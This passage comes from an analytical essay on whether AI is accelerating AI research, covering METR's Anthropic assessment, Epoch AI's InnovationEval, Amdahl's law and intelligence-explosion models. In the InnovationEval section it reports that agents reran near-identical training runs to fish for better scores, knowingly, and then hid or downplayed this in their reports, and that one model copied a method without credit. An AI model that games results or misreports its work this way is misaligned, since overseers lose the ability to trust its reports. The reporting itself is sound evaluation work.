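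METR also tried some tasks without automatic scoring. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving here too. METR describes recent ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

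### Can agents discover a new training method?

Most tests cover one part of the research process, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests an agent on a whole small project, from the first idea to the final write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

Epoch AI began with a recent paper by human researchers that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes during the later stages of training. Epoch AI then asked two models that had never seen the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to each invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for about four months, and no internet access. Epoch AI scored each agent by its technique's improvement over the existing one, as a share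 of SDPO's improvement.

Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's share fell to 15%. That remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

The agents' reports were also misleading. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), then mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. Anyone who used such an agent would have to check all of its work, which would use up some of the time saved.

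Epoch AI's follow-up tests suggest that a lack of ideas only partly explains the low scores. By the time the study was finished, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source, but still fell short of the original score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Anthropic's claim that Claude equals skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment may still be true, because a published paper evidently leaves out many details of the experiment.

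InnovationEval is somewhat unfair to the agents. SDPO worked well enough to publish, but most ideas that researchers try don't. A good human researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing, and it would be useful to know how often. The test also covers only one discovery. But the agents got some help that real researchers don't get, because Epoch AI chose a problem that it knew had a solution.

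The companies can also do more with AI than outside testers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the companies have stronger models that they haven't released and can run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders use. InnovationEval is therefore a poor guide to the most that AI could do inside a leading company, but a better guide to what an agent does when it is stuck and nobody is checking its work.

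### Is AI getting better at choosing what to do?

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement on a small scale. It reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

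Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But the test included only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so, as Anthropic points out, it doesn't compare people and models on equal terms. A model that usually did worse than researchers who had chosen well could still score 64%.

A model can still be useful without outperforming the researcher, because the researcher can ignore its suggestions. It is worth consulting if it often suggests a better next step when the researcher is about to waste time. The improvement over five months also matters more than the level of performance, because Anthropic tested every model on the same 129 moments. The main weakness is that the judge was a Claude model, which might be biased toward the way other Claude models think.

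All of these were small choices within a project that someone else had already chosen. People have mostly made the larger choices, even where agents did nearly everything else. In one Anthropic project on AI safety, agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and decided how to score the answers.

Anthropic argues that this may not hold AI back for long. Like its co-founder Jack Clark, it thinks that most progress is incremental, and it adds that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. Benjamin Todd is similarly optimistic. His extrapolation of Anthropic's automation index, which Mowshowitz reproduces, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly coming close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the first quarter of the work was probably the easiest to automate. If choosing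 research directions, the most important part of the work, is among the last tasks left, the index could rise quickly for months and then level off before models can do it.

The gap between running an experiment and choosing a worthwhile one seems to be closing for small decisions. METR's test-design task and Anthropic's next-step test both show improvement, and METR's result doesn't rely on a company's own claims. For large decisions there is hardly any evidence either way, because the results take so long to arrive. That delay may also slow AI's progress on such decisions. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly, which is why models improved so fast at code and mathematics. A person who chooses a research programme may wait a year to find out whether it was a good choice, and this produces only one example for a model to learn from.

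## How much faster is AI progress because of AI?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the difference. This rough estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the company let outsiders study its internal records. Anthropic has kept most of the evidence private. Some other figures from the company are much higher. Its engineers add eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and staff say AI makes them about twelve times faster.

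The figures differ so much because they measure different things. A labour speed-up is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI. The acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to the research. A company can have a large labour speed-up and a small acceleration factor, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish.

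### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of time that the sped-up task used to take, and s is how many times faster that task has become. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. The four hours of coding shrink to half an hour, but the other four hours of work remain, so the day's work now takes four and a half hours. The researcher is about 1.8 times faster overall, and would be only twice as fast if coding took no time at all.

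Anthropic's eightfold figure, though, measures how much code engineers produce, not how fast they write it. If research still needed the same mix of code and other work, the researcher in the example could do at most twice as much research and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means the mix has changed. Agents may write longer code than a person would for the same job. People also ask agents for code they would once have done without. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments had once not seemed worth the day or two of coding they required, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

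The extra experiments are presumably worth less, on average, than the ones people already thought worth two days of work. But they are worth something, so 1.8 may be a little low. A researcher who can test ten ideas with little effort can spend less time working out which one is best.

A large rise in activity can produce only a small rise in results even if none of the extra activity is wasted. For example, AI might make coding 2.8 times faster at a software company that then releases only 30% more software. By Amdahl's law, this would happen without any waste if coding had been a little over a third of the work behind a release. In AI research, the equivalent of a release is getting a new method into one of an AI company's main models.

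### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. With AI, the developers took 19% longer, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The blogger cocoaphony (2025), in *AI makes them slower*, thought the main lesson of the trial was this gap between reported and measured productivity, more than the slowdown.

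That judgement has held up. The slowdown is now out of date, because it concerned tools from a time when the best models had time horizons of about an hour. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reproduced by Conffab, describes the problems it met. Many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which made the measured speed-up too small. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

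The refusals don't settle the question either, because they show only that developers like working with AI. The developers in the first trial liked it too, even though it was slowing them down.

METR's more recent pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, which avoids the refusals because everyone gets an AI model. It found a speed-up of 1.8 times from the newer model. That result is more trustworthy than an opinion, but it comes from a single task.

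Most of the evidence about labour speed-ups inside Anthropic is opinion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 the median researcher there said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. In April, the average answer for Mythos Preview was about four times. By October, the average was about twelve times for the company's most capable internal model, based on informal Slack polls where staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

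There are good reasons to discount them. Todd points out that the heaviest users of AI are the most likely to answer. In spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true labour speed-up from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 times rather than four, which by Todd's calculation would make overall progress only about 1.2 times faster. A separate staff survey, which Anthropic used in February to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, also had serious faults. METR (2026) reviewed it and criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

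The rise from two to twelve is more reliable than either number only if the bias in the answers stayed constant, and it may not have. To answer the question, staff have to imagine doing their present work without AI, which gets harder the longer they have used it. Many would now be imagining work they would never have attempted by hand.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment is based on the models instead of the researchers. If AI is speeding up research, new models should be improving faster than they used to.

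METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. METR didn't try the unreleased models, but it saw their scores and the dates when most employees got access to them. Outsiders usually have to judge the pace of progress from public launches, which may come months later or not at all.

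METR compared models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if no single test suits both. Steady growth on this scale corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to its later models. The second trend was about 1.9 times as steep, which means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

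| Estimate | Present rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 both unsurprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption moves the result between 1.1 and 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, progress would have hardly accelerated, so the benchmark scores alone can't establish that it has doubled.

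METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including them would hide some of Anthropic's real improvement.

The overall judgement of about two also relies on evidence that METR saw but could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with that judgement.

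METR guesses that other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. Lifland and colleagues translate the 80% into an acceleration factor of 1.7 from AI alone. AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

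If AI has doubled the pace of progress, its labour speed-up must be considerably larger than two times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that speed-up at roughly ten times. This is close to the staff's own estimate of twelve times, but it comes from a model with several uncertain assumptions, so it only mildly supports the polls.

Time horizons give a partial check on the index, because they are also growing a little under twice as fast as in METR's original trend. However, Todd notes that scores on the two measures tend to move together, so the measures may share faults. Part of the speed-up in time horizons dates from 2024, before AI could have contributed much to it.

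### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer. Models are weakest at vaguer work, such as choosing what to research, and progress there could be much slower. OpenAI's agents do worse on employees' requests than on METR's tests, which is a reason to take this limit seriously.

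Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most of the answers right. Two models that score 97% and 98% could differ greatly in ability, but the index would have few hard questions left to tell them apart. This makes the recent trend noisier and could also hide real gains, in which case the estimate would be too low.

The earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Todd wrote that the company had been lagging on the public version of the index and might have just caught up. The all-developer figure of 1.4 suggests that some of the improvement was catching up, but doesn't prove it. A company that is behind can grow quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already found, but it can't keep doing this once it is in front.

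Hiring may also explain the speed-up, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. But Cotra argues that companies needed steady growth in staff and compute just to keep up the old pace, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For hiring to explain the speed-up, Anthropic would have had to hire faster than before or hire much better people, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

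People can also speed up progress with new inventions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That acceleration came from a new kind of model, not from automated research. A similar advance at Anthropic could produce the same steep line on a chart, and at least one researcher there preferred an explanation of this general kind, according to the published quotation, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

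On the other side, METR lists closer automation among the reasons that the true acceleration could be higher. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and he thought METR's result should have surprised nobody. It did surprise some careful forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. His estimate deserves some weight because he had been right to doubt self-reports in the past, but METR had data that he lacked.

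### Did larger training runs cause the jump?

A model can improve because its developer found better methods or because the developer spent more compute on training it. After one unusually large training run, scores would jump and then go back to rising at the old rate. If research itself had become faster, the faster rise would continue.

Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index. Outside estimates put it roughly on the existing trend on Epoch AI's public index. Todd noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and that Anthropic might have brought forward gains it could not keep repeating. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more plausible explanation than AI research having begun to speed up its own progress.

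METR based its answer partly on newer models that Anthropic had not released, which made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that someone could still argue for a single jump from the public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out. METR also examined Anthropic's records of training compute and says it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

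This seems enough to reject a jump on its own, but not a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores fit quite well with a large step at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, or 1.69 times if the new model took ten weeks to affect research. dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than the smaller Opus 4.7, and suspects that METR's statement about compute explains only the steeper slope. On this reading, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently. Each new trend line rests on a handful of models, so readers can't choose between the two versions with any confidence, but both include a substantial acceleration.

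A stronger challenge to METR's 80% concerns a different use of compute. Companies need chips for experiments as well as for the training runs that produce their models, and METR's statement covers the second use. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that researchers who can test more ideas give the company a reason to buy more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a model in which

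software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do and they have the same chips, progress becomes about 1.46 times faster. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI's direct contribution accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's direct contribution.

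The calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity. That would have been difficult, because chips are scarce and the company also needs them for training and for customers. If the increase was smaller, AI's share would be higher. AI's share also depends on what counts as its contribution. The extra chips would have been much less useful without agents to write experiments, and those experiments would have waited in a queue without the extra chips. An estimate of what would happen without AI could reasonably credit it with both, but an estimate of whether a limit on chips would slow progress should count them separately, as Tadepalli does.

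### How much can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and to explain when a conclusion depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

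The company says the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive, Brinsa reports. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. The company's reason is plausible, since a method that doubled the pace of research would be very valuable to a rival. But the company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

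Outsiders can check some of the work because the chart of AECI scores is public, and dprkay used it to fit other lines to the scores. But Cotra points out that the reasons for concluding that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress are redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the full version either. Full publication might not end the argument. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

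METR's independence also had limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all of this, which counts in its favour, but it still depends on the companies it assesses for future access, and it says that criticizing redactions could affect that access.

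A company's public estimate of the speed-up can be less informative than its private one. In August, Anthropic published a report describing the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be statistically meaningful. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that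 the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

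## Would the acceleration feed on itself?

The acceleration might feed on itself, but most published estimates fall close to the line between progress that keeps accelerating and progress that fades. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but a company could stay at that speed for years without accelerating further. For the acceleration to feed on itself, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. In the extreme case, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, better software alone would compress years of progress into months.

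### A model of the feedback loop

Most analyses adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth in a whole economy. A simple version needs two quantities. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a company gets from a fixed set of chips. Let Q be all the research anyone has ever done on that software. Then

A ∝ Q^r

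The exponent r is the return to research. Doubling total research doubles A if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. The model already includes diminishing returns, because even at r = 1 each doubling of A takes as much new research as all earlier research combined.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's chips stay the same. When A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast:

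dQ/dt ∝ A

To double A, the company has to multiply Q by 2^(1/r). The next doubling needs the same multiplication from a higher starting point, which means 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But the company now has twice as many AI researchers to do it. Dividing by two gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

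| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. At r = 2, that time is less than two years. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

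The model assumes that AI researchers need no chips for experiments, no new data and no time for training runs, and that they never depend on people. It also assumes that they become more numerous but not smarter. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. The model also leaves out something that could speed progress up, which is the extra chips a company could buy with the money its better AI earns.

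It also omits the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats as a separate quantity. The jump could be large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

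Because of this jump, progress could be fast even with r below 1. If automation cut the first doubling from six months to one, then at r = 0.8 ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold gain) would take about two years. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but all ten would still take less than half the time they would at a steady six months per doubling.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that produced it. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures gives an r of 1.07.

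Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, most of them academic economists, use a value of 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. The table compares these figures with earlier ones that Tadepalli collected, including those from Erdil and colleagues' 2024 study of computer chess.

| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
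|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Forethought's earlier paper | Several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency, staff and chips | 1 | none |
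| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the data whether r is above or below 1. The inputs are also poor. For the estimates shown here, Ho and Whitfill measured a field's research effort by the number of papers published in it. That misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique borrowed from computer vision for language models. They think counting more outside research might raise r, because academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside AI companies.

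A different problem probably makes the estimates too high. Companies were buying far more compute in the same years, and some of the best ideas work well only with a lot of it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It helps a lot in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. The estimates may therefore credit researchers with gains that also depended on more compute. I give this problem more weight than the missing papers, because the model is about what happens when the chip supply stops growing.

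Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and several prominent academics. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

This assumes that no other bottleneck appears and that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time multiplies the pace of research by about 2.6. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Tadepalli and Ord, 2026) assumes that doubling the number at most doubles the pace, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If the pace exactly doubles and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

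Tadepalli also objects that the simple model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency determines how much AI labour the chips supply, and capability determines what share of research tasks AI can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

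Tadepalli estimates that gains in capability probably would feed on themselves and that gains in efficiency are on the borderline. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges in the published evidence, both fed on themselves in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It also leaves out the possibility that companies run short of compute for training and experiments, which is the main reason to doubt that an explosion would happen.

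### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Suppose a lab has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week, and each experiment takes one researcher a week. AI then gives the lab the equivalent of a hundred researchers. If labour and compute are complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the other, the lab still runs ten experiments a week and the labour of the other ninety researchers goes unused.

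If labour and compute are substitutes, those ninety researchers can make up for the missing chips. They might find bugs before a run starts, or predict a result well enough that nobody needs to run the experiment. The lab could then learn nearly ten times as much from the same chips. In an intermediate case that economists often use, results grow with the square root of labour, so ten times the researchers produce about 3.2 times the results.

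Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements at AI companies, and got opposite answers from two models. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the baseline model but strong complements in the second, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on research compute and wages.

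The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. If a method that works in a small model usually works in a large one, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If it often fails at full size, they need experiments near that size, and a company has enough compute for only a few. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves because, as Chan and colleagues note, they improve the experiments and the largest training runs in the same proportion.

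Even the intermediate case could stop the acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, and they give compute the same weight in producing results. At their highest estimate, r = 1.89, each doubling of A needs 1.44 times as much research as the last. If research needed no experiments, doubling the AI labour would double the research, and the next doubling of A would take 0.72 times as long. If labour has a weight of only one-third, doubling it produces only 1.26 times as much research, so the next doubling of A takes 1.15 times as long and progress slows.

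The result depends heavily on that weight. In a separate analysis of Anthropic, Tadepalli gave labour a weight of 0.55. With that figure and the same r, each doubling would take 0.99 times as long as the last, so progress would be almost exactly steady.

Researchers tend to think compute would hold them back. In the interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so a huge supply of AI labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

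However, these people developed their habits when researchers' time was scarce. A company with millions of automated researchers would have good reason to look for methods that need fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, or find improvements that need no experiments. Nobody has shown how much these approaches could reduce the need for experiments.

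In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Compute used for agents can't be used for experiments, so the increase suggests that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth the lost experiments. But the share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, so OpenAI may have been giving up very few experiments.

In practice, companies also keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI can bring in more revenue to pay for more chips, and those chips make AI more capable again. This second loop could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not. It would be slower, because factories, data centres and power supplies take time to build.

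### Training runs, easy gains and results that are hard to check

Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can last three months or more. In the model above, at r = 2, the software's fourth doubling takes only 2.1 months, which is less time than such a run takes now.

Ord proves that progress can approach infinity in a finite time, as the most extreme forecasts predict, only if the time needed to build each generation of AI shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every generation takes at least three months to build, those forecasts can't come true, however much better each generation is. But growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor.

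The length of training runs is a good argument against infinite progress but a weaker one against very fast progress. Companies can also improve a model between major training runs by giving it more training or better tools. Ord still expects that the time per generation cannot fall below some minimum.

The easiest gains may run out first, which could make a temporary spurt look like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose cost comes from two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same at first, even cutting the cost of one to zero would only halve the total. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

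In Anthropic's test, Claude made a training program 52 times faster. That is an impressive gain, but such limits apply to this kind of work. A company could get several large gains like this in one year and very few in the next. The acceleration would continue only if AI kept finding new things to improve.

It is harder for the acceleration to feed on itself where results take a long time to check. A computer can time a piece of code in minutes, whereas a new model design may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve quickly at mathematics and at making algorithms more efficient, but much more slowly at work with no clear score.

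Data could limit progress in the same way. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Biology experiments produce answers much more slowly.

The usual reply is that AI research doesn't need to wait for biology. Much of it is coding, and agents can test whether a change to a training method helped. A narrow acceleration might also lead to a broad one if it produced a method that let models learn new skills from very little data. This seems possible to me, but it depends on a future discovery, which should make people less confident about dates.

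### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate and concludes, in four steps, that if AI has doubled the pace of capability progress at Anthropic, it must be making the researchers there roughly ten times faster.

1. **AI caused the doubling.** METR credits AI with most of the acceleration but is unsure how much. Cotra allows for this by using a range in the next step.

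2. **Training compute kept growing at its old rate.** Capability depends on training compute and on algorithmic progress. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it had to more than double to make the total twice as fast. When algorithms supply half of normal progress, they must improve three times as fast. When they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

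3. **Labour and experiments matter equally.** This is the square-root case from the example above, so the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Squaring two to three gives four to nine.

4. **Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.** After several months at the higher speed, it takes more labour just to keep the same pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

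The third assumption has the largest effect. If labour's weight is only one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, researchers would need to be 8 to 27 times faster even before the fourth step. With equal weights, the figure would fall to between 2 and 4.5 if Anthropic doubled its compute for experiments relative to the old trend. Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments, so ten is a reasonable middle figure with a very wide range around it.

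Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. This is much more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much as one person. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved such a speed-up however many people it hired.

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if doubling the pace of progress takes ten times as much labour, as in her calculation, AI would have to make researchers many times faster than they are now to double it again. Whether it will depends on how much each new model adds to their speed.

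Cunningham and colleagues propose a test for this that works while people still do part of the research. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, takes roughly 15% better algorithms. The next point is harder to gain, so if r is 1, research effort has to rise by about 15% to keep the same pace. If a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by more than 15%, progress can accelerate without additional people or chips.

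In September 2026, they concluded that AI had not reached this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly the time between the two models, AI went from giving Anthropic's researchers no clear benefit to speeding them up fourfold, by the staff's own generous estimate. That is about 9% per point. The authors thought this figure was rising and might soon pass the threshold.

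The acceleration may already be feeding on itself. The average speed-up in the staff polls tripled between April and October, which would meet the threshold if it came from a gain of seven points or fewer on the index. If labour is only half of research effort, the gain would have to be less than four points. The polls were emoji votes, so I wouldn't put much trust in a conclusion based on them, but a company with better records could do the same calculation properly.

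### Why experts disagree, and what would change their minds

At the July 2025 Georgetown workshop, participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues report that the participants often talked past each other, because they had different ideas of how automation works. The report describes four, and proposes many kinds of evidence that companies could collect. Some of it would help to tell the four apart:

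| Idea of automation | What happens | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
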